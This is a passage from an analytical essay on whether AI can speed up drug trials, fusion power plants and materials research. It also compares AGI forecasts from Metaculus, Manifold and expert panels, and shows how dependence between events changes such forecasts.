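Faster recruitment probably offers the largest time saving that needs no new science. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) puts median recruitment time at more than 16 months in 2025, which is longer than the year that patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial will spend taking the drug. If a drug needed three successive trials and each recruited in 4 months instead of 16, it would arrive three years sooner. AI could search medical records for suitable patients, but hospitals would have to open those records and patients would have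 to agree. For a rare disease, there may be too few suitable patients.

Regulators have begun to adopt AI, though mostly in ways that would not shorten trials. Roland reports that the FDA is using it in its own work and has drafted guidance for companies that use it, and that Japan's drug agency has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer. These steps might speed up reviews, but changing what companies have to prove would save more time. Epoch AI mentions mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update each year without restarting the approval process. Regulators could extend that approach to other families of similar treatments, or approve more drugs provisionally while trials continue. Voters would then have to accept that some patients would take drugs that turned out not to work.

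### Slowed ageing as the hardest case

These changes would all help less with ageing, because its effects take decades to appear. A drug that slows ageing would at first make almost no difference to how many people die. Suppose the risk of death doubles every eight years, roughly as it does in adults, and a drug slows ageing by a fifth. After five years of treatment, people would be biologically one year younger than without it, and their risk of death would be about 8 percent lower. After ten years, it would be about 16 percent lower.

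Researchers would need a very large trial to see this. If 20,000 older people took part, half of them took the drug, and about 2 percent died each year at the start, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly nine or ten years. For a drug that immediately cut deaths by a fifth, the same trial would take less than two years. More participants would shorten the wait, but only up to a point, because the benefit builds up slowly.

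The alternative is a surrogate called an ageing clock, which estimates a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in their blood. Insilico says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six different clocks. But those patients had a serious lung disease, and a drug that relieved it might change their blood without slowing ageing in healthy people. To prove that a clock predicts longer life, researchers would ideally test it with a treatment already known to extend people's lives. They don't have one yet, so a regulator that accepts a clock risks approving drugs that don't help people live longer.

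### What would settle the dispute

Better data on phase 2 trials would help most, because AI has not yet made a visible difference there. If 60 out of 100 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 2, instead of the usual 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison would have to cover similar diseases and separate drugs with new targets from those with familiar ones.

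Settling the dispute about speed would require different data. Companies know how much of each trial's time goes to recruitment, treatment, analysis and waiting for the next step, but they mostly publish only the totals. Publishing the breakdown would show how much of the ten years is fixed. For laboratories, a randomised trial could give experienced scientists the latest AI and measure how long they take to produce results that others can repeat. The trial with novices shows that such an experiment is possible.

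Rentosertib will be an early test of both questions. If recruiting its 320 patients takes the typical 16 months, the last patient will finish treatment around the start of 2029. A good result would show that AI can find a new target and a drug that works on it. Approval within months of that result would also weaken the claim that institutions can't move faster. If the drug works but the industry's median is still ten years in the early 2030s, Amodei will have been right about discovery, and his critics right about how long patients must wait.

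## Evidence from energy: fusion, materials and construction

Developers of energy technologies such as fusion avoid the main delay in medicine, which is following patients to see how a treatment affects them. But they usually have to build a machine before they can test it, which also takes years. AI can greatly speed up energy development only if most of the remaining work is research, or if AI also speeds up manufacturing and construction.

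In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation. The rest includes prototypes, physical tests, regulators, supply chains and the replacement of whole fleets. If so, even infinitely fast AI would speed the field up only about 1.4 times. He thinks similar limits might apply to fusion, but allows for a surprise once researchers cross some threshold. Because his percentages are guesses, the record of how fusion companies have spent their time is better evidence.

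### What AI has done for fusion

Much magnetic fusion research uses tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines in which magnets hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. Plasma that touches the wall cools and can damage the machine, so a control system has to keep adjusting the magnets.

In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used reinforcement learning to control the magnets of a tokamak called TCV. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns from a score which ones work. The trained program controlled the real magnets well enough to hold the plasma in complex shapes, according to Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025). It still had significant drawbacks compared with ordinary control systems. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023),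 a follow-up from the same institutions, reported that the accuracy of plasma shapes improved by up to 65 percent in simulation and that training for a new task took a third of the time or less. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

Others extended the technique. *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Seo, Kim and colleagues that used it to avoid tearing instabilities, in which the magnetic field inside the plasma breaks and reconnects, letting heat escape. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) used it to control the magnets of DIII-D, an American tokamak. But the move from demonstration to routine use has been slow. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a different AI method that shaped plasma precisely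 on TCV, and lists routine operation as future work.

In October 2025, DeepMind formalised a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The two had already worked together for four years, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). DeepMind's simulator, TORAX, predicts how heat, electric current and matter move through a plasma, so CFS can test operating plans before SPARC starts. AI agents search these simulations for plans that produce the most fusion energy within the machine's limits. Other programs learn to sweep the plasma's hot exhaust along the wall so no single spot takes all the heat. None of this changes SPARC's core design, as Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* points out.

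A manager at Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) says TORAX saved "countless hours" in setting up simulations. In January 2026, CFS announced a virtual copy of SPARC that it is developing with Nvidia and Siemens (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Bob Mumgaard, the company's chief executive, said the virtual copy would compress years of manual experiments into weeks of simulation. CFS can't check this forecast until SPARC produces data to compare with the simulations.

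AI has contributed much less to the other steps. Sweeping the exhaust would protect the wall, but a power plant also needs wall materials that survive years of heat and radiation. Better plasma control would not produce the fuel either. Many companies plan to use tritium, which is rare. Helion, a company in Washington State, plans to use helium-3, another rare gas, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*.

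Fusion licensing has become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. American regulators treat fusion like particle accelerators and hospitals rather than nuclear reactors, and Congress confirmed this approach in 2024. *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant* (Shanahan, 2026) reports that Helion received its state licences in June 2026, about a year after it broke ground.

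### SPARC

According to Shankland, experts who reviewed early plans for SPARC mainly doubted that CFS could make the magnets. A large prototype worked in 2021, and a second type of magnet, for pulsed currents, worked in 2024. CFS installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets, each weighing 24 tonnes, in January 2026, and had tested 13 by late August. An independent panel has validated test results for the main magnet, Nuclear Engineering International reported. About five years after the prototype settled the main scientific worry, CFS had still not tested all 18, and AI that designed the magnet instantly in 2021 would not have shortened those years.

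CFS has kept fairly close to its recent dates. In October 2025, it expected to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. In January, Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure* reported that all 18 magnets would be in place by the end of summer and that CFS aimed for net fusion energy in 2027. CFS probably missed the magnet target, since it had tested only 13 by late August. In July, Mumgaard said SPARC was about 80 percent complete and gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

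SPARC's operators will start with weak plasmas and increase the power gradually. The goal is a Q above 1, where Q is the fusion energy divided by the energy needed to sustain the plasma. CFS designed SPARC to exceed a Q of 10, so it could fall far short of its design target and still meet this goal. But meeting it would still fall short of the lowest energy milestone, net electricity. CFS plans to reach that milestone with ARC, a 400-megawatt plant due to open in Virginia in the early 2030s.

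CFS is already seeking permits for ARC, and in April 2026 it applied to join the regional grid. American plants typically wait 55 months to connect, which for ARC would mean late 2030. By applying before SPARC was finished, CFS may have kept this wait from delaying ARC. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from CFS. Google's parent company has invested in CFS, and Google's AI laboratory is helping with SPARC, so Google's optimism about AI and fusion isn't independent evidence.

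### Helion

Helion's machine compresses pulses of plasma with magnets. As the plasma expands, it changes the magnetic field and drives a current back into the capacitors, so the machine needs no steam turbine. In February 2026, the company said its prototype, Polaris, had reached 150 million °C and was the first private machine to produce measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, according to OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reported that Helion says commercial operation needs 250 to 300 million °C.

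Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, compared the company's current promises with its earlier ones.

| Machine | Earlier promise | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, prototype | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | "Demonstrating electricity from fusion", which need not be net |
| Orion, first plant | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028, at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030 |

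Orion has slipped less than the table suggests. When Helion announced the Microsoft deal in 2023, it allowed a year after startup to reach 50 megawatts, so full power in 2029 would match the original plan. The change to Polaris is more serious, because Helion has dropped the goal of "net electricity", which was supposed to show that Orion could work. Helion says the term was poorly defined. In October, it still aimed to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*, and it must pay penalties if it fails.

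Two papers published in 2026 question the physics of Helion's approach. The physicist Timothée Nicolas argues that a machine like Polaris probably can't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner, also a physicist, doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons, which the approach requires. Helion replies that it recovers electricity far more efficiently than past machines and does so before the nuclei cool. Nicolas describes himself as pessimistic about every fusion company, but Helion publishes less than its competitors, so outsiders can't easily check its reply.

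This design depends heavily on electrical efficiency. Helion's chief executive says existing power electronics lose 5 to 10 percent of the electricity passing through them, and that halving the losses could double a plant's output. For example, if each pulse circulates 100 units of electricity, fusion adds 15 and the electronics lose 10, the plant has 5 left to sell. Cutting the loss to 5 would leave it with 10. The US government has offered Helion up to $175 million to develop better components, but they won't be ready for Orion's launch.

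Helion therefore still faces a research problem, whereas CFS mainly faces a manufacturing one, unless SPARC's results are unexpected. Good simulations could help Helion more, because they might reveal a fatal flaw before it finishes a plant. BEST, a Chinese tokamak, is closer to CFS's situation. Its builders plan to finish construction by the end of 2027 and demonstrate electricity from fusion around 2030, according to *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

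### How much sooner could a first plant open?

CFS started in 2018, so if ARC opens in 2032, the project will have taken 14 years. Nobody has published how those years divide, so suppose that design, simulation and analysis take four, and manufacturing, construction, permits and tests take ten.

| What AI speeds up | Total time | Project speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 years | None |
| Desk work, 10 times | 10.4 years | 1.3 times |
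| Desk work, instantly | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| Desk work, 10 times, and everything else, 2 times | 5.4 years | 2.6 times |

As with medicines, faster thinking alone saves only a few years. But a fusion project has less fixed time than a clinical trial, because more workers, factories or robots could make the magnets faster. The main exception is testing for wear. Finding out how a wall holds up after ten years of radiation may take ten years, unless engineers can reproduce the damage faster in a test.

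Projects now under way can gain less from AI than the table suggests, because most of SPARC's design work is over. AI that arrives in 2027 could help CFS run SPARC, revise ARC and organise construction, but it would help more with a second generation of plants.

### From a predicted crystal to a battery

Materials research looks more favourable to AI, because a laboratory can make a gram of powder much faster than a company can build a tokamak. AI has predicted millions of crystals, but before one can be used in a battery, chemists have to find a recipe for it, confirm that they made the right crystal, and measure its properties. Engineers then have to make it into an electrode, test it in a working cell, and learn to produce it by the tonne. Materials for solar cells go through similar steps. A crystal that passes the first test can still fail later because it reacts with the rest of the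 cell, wears out, or contains an expensive element.

Robots have sped up some of these steps. In *Infrastructure First*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite one automated laboratory that made more than two target materials a day and another system that could form up to 6,048 thin films a day. A chemist working by hand rarely manages more than about ten organic reactions a day. In their own water-testing laboratory, a robot station did 40 to 45 tests a day, while a skilled person did 12 to 15. The robot moved at about human speed but did more tests because it worked longer hours.

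Even at two materials a day, a laboratory would need almost 1,400 years to make a million predicted crystals, and a hundred such laboratories would need 14. AI therefore has to be good at choosing which crystals to make. The number of materials made also doesn't show how many were new or how many worked well in a device.

Existing robot laboratories are also specialised. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese laboratory that autonomously made thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. Such systems are good at varying the ingredients in a fixed procedure, but researchers working on new problems often change the procedure itself, which makes an expensive machine hard to justify. Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues hope that general-purpose AI models will let robots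 use ordinary equipment as people do. In early 2025, they found that developers had barely begun to build such models for laboratories.

AI may do best where trial and error is fast. Testing a film's conductivity might take minutes, but testing whether a battery survives 4,000 charges, at two hours per cycle, takes 333 days, however quickly a robot made the cell. Researchers could shorten this if they found early measurements that reliably predicted lifetime, much as a surrogate outcome shortens a drug trial. These measurements would be easier to validate than surrogate outcomes, because researchers can run thousands of batteries until they fail.

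### Getting cheaper by making more

Solar panels and batteries became cheap mainly because companies made so many of them. Engineers call the pattern a learning curve. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost of the next one falls by roughly the same percentage, the learning rate:

cost after *n* doublings = first cost × (1 − learning rate)^*n*

Suppose a company has made 1,000 panels, the next costs $100, and the learning rate is 20 percent, meaning that the cost falls by 20 percent each time total production doubles. After 2,000 panels, the cost is $80. After ten doublings, or about a million panels, it is about $11. Production lowers costs because workers make fewer mistakes, engineers improve the machines, and larger factories spread their costs over more panels. But production may not cause all of the fall, because research also reduces costs and cheaper panels attract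 more buyers, which increases production.

The first of three ways AI could add to this is by finding a better design. In the example, a design that made panels 20 percent cheaper would lower their cost as much as doubling the total number ever made. That saves little time if sales are growing fast, but a lot if they have levelled off. A company that had made the same number of panels every year for 20 years would need another 20 to double its total.

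AI could also help factories learn more from each batch by finding the causes of defects sooner. If that raised the learning rate to 25 percent, a panel would cost under $6 after ten doublings, about half as much. Finally, robots could speed up the doublings. Only the first of these three is a research breakthrough in the usual sense, and the other two require AI to work well inside factories.

Nobody can know fusion's learning rate before companies have built several plants. It may be low, because a company that builds large plants one at a time has far fewer chances to correct mistakes than one that makes millions of solar panels.

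### From one plant to a tenth of the world's energy

Supplying a tenth of the electricity the world used in 2025 would take about 800 plants of ARC's size running constantly, or nearly ten doublings from a single plant. Electricity is about a fifth of final energy use, so supplying a tenth of that total would take roughly 4,000 plants, or 12 doublings.

If the first fusion plant opened in 2032 and the number of plants then doubled every two years, about as fast as solar panels have multiplied, fusion would supply a tenth of today's energy use by about 2056. If the number doubled every three years, it would take until 2068. Reaching a tenth of actual energy use would take somewhat longer in both cases, because energy use is growing. The two-year rate seems optimistic because each plant needs hundreds of tonnes of magnets, a site, a permit and a grid connection.

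AI's effect on the pace of construction therefore matters more than its effect on when the first plant opens. Opening the first plant five years sooner brings wide use forward by five years. Cutting the doubling time from three years to two brings it forward by 12 years, over the 12 doublings needed. In the industrial explosion Forethought describes, growth accelerates. If the first three doublings took two years each and each later group of three took half as long as the one before, all 12 doublings would take a little over 11 years, and fusion would reach a tenth of energy use in 2043. Much of the disagreement about energy after AGI is about whether robots can make construction accelerate like this.

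Even if fusion works, it might never become cheap enough to compete with solar panels and batteries, which are already far along their learning curves and which AI could also improve. An energy breakthrough after AI might therefore consist of cheap solar panels installed in very large numbers.

### Energy and biotechnology compared

| | Fusion | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Developers can check it against past machines | Poor at predicting results in patients |
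| Cost of one attempt | Possibly billions of dollars | Perhaps a few hundred million |
| Regulation | In the US, similar to particle accelerators | Successive trials in people |
| Time to a first product | Mostly building | Mostly trials |
| Time to wide use | Decades at past rates | Years, if people can afford it |

An attempt at fusion can cost more than an attempt at a new drug. CFS has raised $4 billion, partly for ARC, and by September 2026 SPARC had not run. Deloitte's average of $2.67 billion for a new drug includes the cost of failures, so if about one drug in ten succeeds, each attempt costs less than $300 million. A drug company can divide its money among several drugs, while a fusion company may get only one attempt. But once a tokamak works, its operators can try a new idea on the next pulse, whereas a drug company that wants to change its molecule has to start again.

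Simulation should therefore speed up the first fusion plant more than the first cure. After that, medicine has the advantage, because wide use of fusion needs thousands of plants, while a pill may need only one factory. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, a first fusion plant might plausibly open before a cure for a major disease won approval. The cure might still reach most patients long before fusion supplied a tenth of the world's energy.

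### What the next machines could show

SPARC could provide an unusually clear test of AI's value to fusion research. CFS could run pulses planned by its engineers and pulses planned by AI in random order, then compare how much fusion energy each set produced. If the AI's plans were months faster in reaching a Q above 1, AI would have sped up the experiments as well as the simulations. For Helion, the most useful evidence would be independent measurements of the electricity entering and leaving Polaris over a full pulse.

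Evidence about construction will have to wait for the second and third ARC plants. CFS could publish how long each plant takes to design, permit, manufacture, assemble and connect to the grid. A third plant that took half as long as the first would support the learning curve if the time was saved through ordinary practice, and Forethought's view if it was saved by having robots do the assembly. If the desk work shrank to almost nothing and the plants still took as long to build, fusion energy would remain decades from wide use even with very capable AI.

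## What forecasters expect, and how dependence changes a forecast

The date when fusion supplies a tenth of the world's energy depends largely on whether robots speed up construction, so a forecast for fusion depends on a forecast for AI. Most published forecasts give one date and leave the assumption about AI unstated. A few surveys and forecasting websites include questions about one technology given that another has arrived, or about which will come first.

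### When forecasters expect AGI

The largest set of forecasts is on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who registers. On 26 October 2026, the median date for the first "general AI" among about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030. They saw a one in four chance that it would arrive before late March 2028 and the same chance that it would arrive after October 2036. To count, a single system has to pass a long conversation test against judges who try to expose it and assemble a complicated model car with a robot, among other things. The tests for "weakly general AI" are easier and don't require a robot, and about 1,800 forecasters gave it a median date of 3 September 2027.

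These medians can change quickly. Three months earlier, the medians on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were October 2032 for general AI and August 2028 for the weaker kind.

The forecasts also don't fit together well. On another question, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and a superintelligence might exist before anyone had built a robot good enough for the general AI question. But different people answer each question, and they don't have to check that their answers are consistent.

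Experts expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

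The 2050 forecast is conditional on AGI arriving this century. With a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in about 2057. By the same arithmetic, the experts' forecast implies about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, while the Metaculus forecast is 75 percent by October 2036. Different definitions of AGI explain part of this gap, and disagreement explains the rest. An AI could pass Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or too expensive to replace one.

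### Five years after AGI

Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can give the same answers, unless they think the arrival date affects what happens in those five years.

| Five years after AGI | Median forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical life extension is widely available | 65% | 88 | November 2025 |
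| Fusion supplies over a tenth of world energy | 20% | 66 | November 2025 |
| Mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | 85 | October 2026 |
| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| World energy use | 422,000 TWh a year | 28 | November 2025 |
| World economic growth | 7.4% a year | 35 | October 2026 |
| Deaths from infectious disease | 71 per 100,000 people a year | 14 | October 2026 |

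A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The figures for the swarm and for fusion come from *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question page that also lists related forecasts.

Very few people have answered these questions. The forecast in Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024) rose from 12 percent in January 2025, with 35 forecasters, to 20 percent that November, with 66. The forecast in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) rose from 46 percent in about September 2024 to 65 percent. In both cases, new forecasters could have moved the median without anyone changing their mind. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on their answers, because nobody will find out who was right until five years after AGI.

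The 20 percent chance given to fusion looks high. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) forecasts 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice today's consumption. Supplying a tenth of that would take about 12,000 plants of ARC's size. A 20 percent chance is hard to justify unless one expects an industrial explosion, or thinks AGI is so far off that fusion will already be common when it arrives.

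The 65 percent for life extension looks high too. A treatment could pass its trials within five years only if it had a dramatic effect or regulators accepted a surrogate outcome. The 14 people who forecast deaths from infectious disease were much more cautious. Their median implies about 6 million deaths a year, far more than Amodei's predictions would suggest.

For comparison, the Metaculus question *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* doesn't assume AGI. In August 2025, its 150 forecasters had a median of April 2080, with a 25 percent chance of March 2061 or earlier and about a one in three chance of a date after 2100. Suppose that AGI has a 75 percent chance of arriving by October 2036, and that whenever it arrives, fusion has a 20 percent chance of reaching a tenth of world energy within five years. Those two figures alone imply a 15 percent chance by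 October 2041, which leaves only 10 of the 25 points for the following two decades. These numbers could all be right, but only if fusion either expands quickly soon after AGI or takes many decades. Perhaps some of the Metaculus forecasters weren't thinking about AGI.

The date of AGI matters even more for the life extension forecast. With Metaculus's date for AGI, the chance of widely available life extension by October 2041 is at least 0.75 × 0.65, or 49 percent. With the expert panel's 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, the chance by 2044 could be as low as 13 percent. People who agree about what AGI would do for medicine could therefore still have very different forecasts for the 2040s.

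### Forecasts of the order itself

Some forecasts are directly about which technology will come first. One example is Natalia_Mendonca's question *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity*, also on Metaculus. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year. The median of 134 forecasters, probably from 2024, was an 89 percent chance that superintelligence would come first, if either happened by 2300. The mean was only 80 percent, so a minority must have put the chance much lower. In October 2026, 92 forecasters on Metaculus gave mind uploading a 0.5 percent chance of preceding AGI.

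The race between AGI and fusion is much closer. As of April 2025, Manifold, a prediction market that people mostly play for fun, gave AGI a 56 percent chance of beating fusion reactors in *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* (Manifold). A reactor counts once it reaches engineering breakeven, when it generates at least enough electricity to run itself. This is close to net electricity, the lowest rung of the energy ladder, while Metaculus forecasts concern the highest. Manifold's *Will we get fusion reactors before 2041?* gave a cure for cancer a 23 percent chance of arriving before fusion reactors. The market's favoured order was therefore AGI, then fusion that powers itself, then a cure for cancer. I would not read much into the 56 percent, because it comes from a free game and predates both AI's recent progress in mathematics and most of SPARC's magnets.

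### Drugs, theorems and the panel's record

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also forecast particular results. Its 339 members include leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, 277 of them answered questions about science, and *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives their median answers.

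| Median expert forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 4% | 7% | 12% |

The experts disagreed widely around these medians. For 2040, a quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of new-drug sales, and another quarter expected a tenth or less. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total spread came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

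The 58 superforecasters predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45 percent of sales in 2040, nearly double the experts' figure. Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the two forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute) checked forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 on 38 questions, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

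A share of sales is also an awkward measure of progress. Suppose regulators approve 50 drugs, and the one that AI discovered sells $10 billion a year while the other 49 sell $200 million each. AI's share is then just over half, although it found only one drug in 50. A share of sales also doesn't measure how long patients wait. In addition, the question covers drugs found with AI methods available after 2022, which on a strict reading could exclude rentosertib because it was discovered earlier.

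The panel expected researchers in different fields to adopt AI at about the same rate. The median expert thought that by 2030, 25 percent of physics papers and 30 percent of papers in materials science and medicine would involve AI, up from about 3 percent in 2022. If medicine still falls behind, slow adoption by researchers is unlikely to be the reason.

AI has already advanced faster in mathematics than the panel expected. The median expert gave AI a 20 percent chance of helping to solve, by 2030, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with Claude and passed its computer checks in November 2026. Experts also expected AI to score 75 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra has already exceeded that score on the hardest level.

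The experts with low forecasts may still turn out to be technically right. Some pointed to Clay's two-year waiting period, and the only prize awarded so far took more than seven years. If the question depends on the prize, the answer for 2027 could be no even though the demonstration came more than a year earlier.

Forecasts about software show a similar pattern. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. These misses are a good reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but they are weak evidence about its drug forecasts, which depend on trials that have barely begun.

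The institute asked its panel about three possible levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI shrinks years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this a 23 percent chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Someone who expects 23 percent to choose "rapid" may be fairly sure that the majority will choose something else. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute). The description also combines fast desk research with new cancer cures, so an expert who expected only the first had no good way to say so.

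### How one forecast changes another

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 0.5 probability of automating most desk research by 2035. She gives fusion power a 0.7 probability of being on sale by 2045 if that happens, and 0.3 if it doesn't. Her overall probability for fusion is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

| | Fusion on sale by 2045 | No fusion on sale by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates research by 2035 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
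| AI doesn't automate research by 2035 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Someone who knew only the two overall probabilities and assumed the events were independent would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and put 0.25 in every cell. That would understate the chances of getting both technologies and of getting neither. Governments that made this mistake and planned for getting exactly one would think that outcome had a probability of 0.5, when it is 0.3.

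Dependence also means that news about AI should change the forecast for fusion. If the forecaster raises her probability for AI from 0.5 to 0.8, her probability for fusion rises from 0.5 to 0.62, even though nothing has happened in fusion research. When Metaculus's date for general AI moved forward by almost two years between July and October 2026, forecasts for energy and medicine should have moved as well, unless forecasters think AI makes no difference to those fields.

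The numbers do not show what causes what. If the forecaster learned only that fusion power was on sale by 2045, she should raise her probability that AI had automated research by 2035 from 0.5 to 0.7, even though fusion did nothing to bring that about. The same table could describe a world in which a long economic boom funded both. The table also does not settle which came first. In the cell where AI has not automated research by 2035 but fusion is on sale by 2045, AI might still have automated research in 2038 and helped to finish the first plant in 2044.

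### Ten steps to cheap AGI

Dependence matters much more in long chains of events. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) broke the arrival of AGI into ten steps and multiplied their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 percent.

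They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that people have already deployed at scale. This is a demanding form of wide use. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
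| It costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Running cost lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. AI would then have to run on roughly a thousandth of the computation they attribute to a brain. For chips and power, they thought manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

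One objection to multiplying the probabilities of the steps is that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "fast", with a 90 percent chance of success at each of ten steps, or "slow", with a 30 percent chance. Each step then has an average chance of 60 percent, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6 percent. The true probability of ten successes is 17 percent, almost 30 times higher, because nearly all of it comes from the fast world.

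Correct conditional probabilities would avoid this mistake. In the same example, the first step has a 60 percent chance of success. Its success is evidence of a fast world, so the second step then has a 75 percent chance, and if that also succeeds, the third has an 84 percent chance. After nine successes, the tenth is nearly as likely to succeed as it would be in a world known to be fast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout. They assumed that a world on track for AGI would have far cheaper chips and would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. Without that assumption, they would have given both steps substantially lower odds. They also thought that the approach of AGI would make regulation and war more likely, so dependence lowered the odds of some other steps. They invited readers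 to substitute their own probabilities and predicted that it would be hard to get a result above 10 percent.

Their method is sound if the numbers are right, but choosing them requires imagining a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, which is very hard. The fourth step assumes that AI can already learn faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, which they considered only 3.8 percent likely. Such an AI could do a great deal of robot design, so their estimate of 60 percent for robots seems low. Raising that estimate to 90 percent, and the one for chips and power to 80 percent, would increase the final result from 0.4 to about 1 percent. Even if every step after the third were certain, the result would be only 3.8 percent, so the disagreement is mostly about the first three steps, particularly cost.

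OpenAI's mathematical results provide some evidence on cost. Leech and colleagues roughly put the price at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each result would have taken a mathematician a month, or 160 hours, the AI cost between about 60 cents and $6 for each hour of human work it replaced. If the roughly ten failures for every success each cost as much, the range becomes about $7 to $67. So AI may already do some expert work for around $25 an hour, although these results are not evidence about jobs such as plumbing or nursing.

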